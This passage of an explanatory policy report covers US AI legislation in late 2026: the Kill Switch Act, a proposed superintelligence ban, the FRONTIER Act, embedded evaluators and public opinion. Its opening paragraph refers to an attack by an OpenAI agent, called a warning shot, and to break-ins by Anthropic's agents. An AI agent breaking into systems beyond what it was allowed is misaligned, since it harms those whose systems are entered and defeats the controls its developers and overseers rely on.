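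Calling the attack a warning shot for the world, rather than for OpenAI, implies that other developers' agents will do similar things, which the break-ins by Anthropic's agents support. But it also treats a failure of OpenAI's own controls and training as everybody's problem. The term "warning shot" also implies that a worse attack will follow, which this attack alone can't establish.

### The proposals in December 2026

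By early December, none of these bills had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress began in January. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar was also in committee. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill would pause work on systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations until a federal review process existed, ban superintelligence permanently, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

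The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill on oversight of leading AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was adding audit requirements for AI that helps build new AI and expanding incident reporting. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

Voluntary measures moved faster. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on AI self-improvement. thezvi welcomes the evaluators but says AI companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The White House and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

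In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and every member voted, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.
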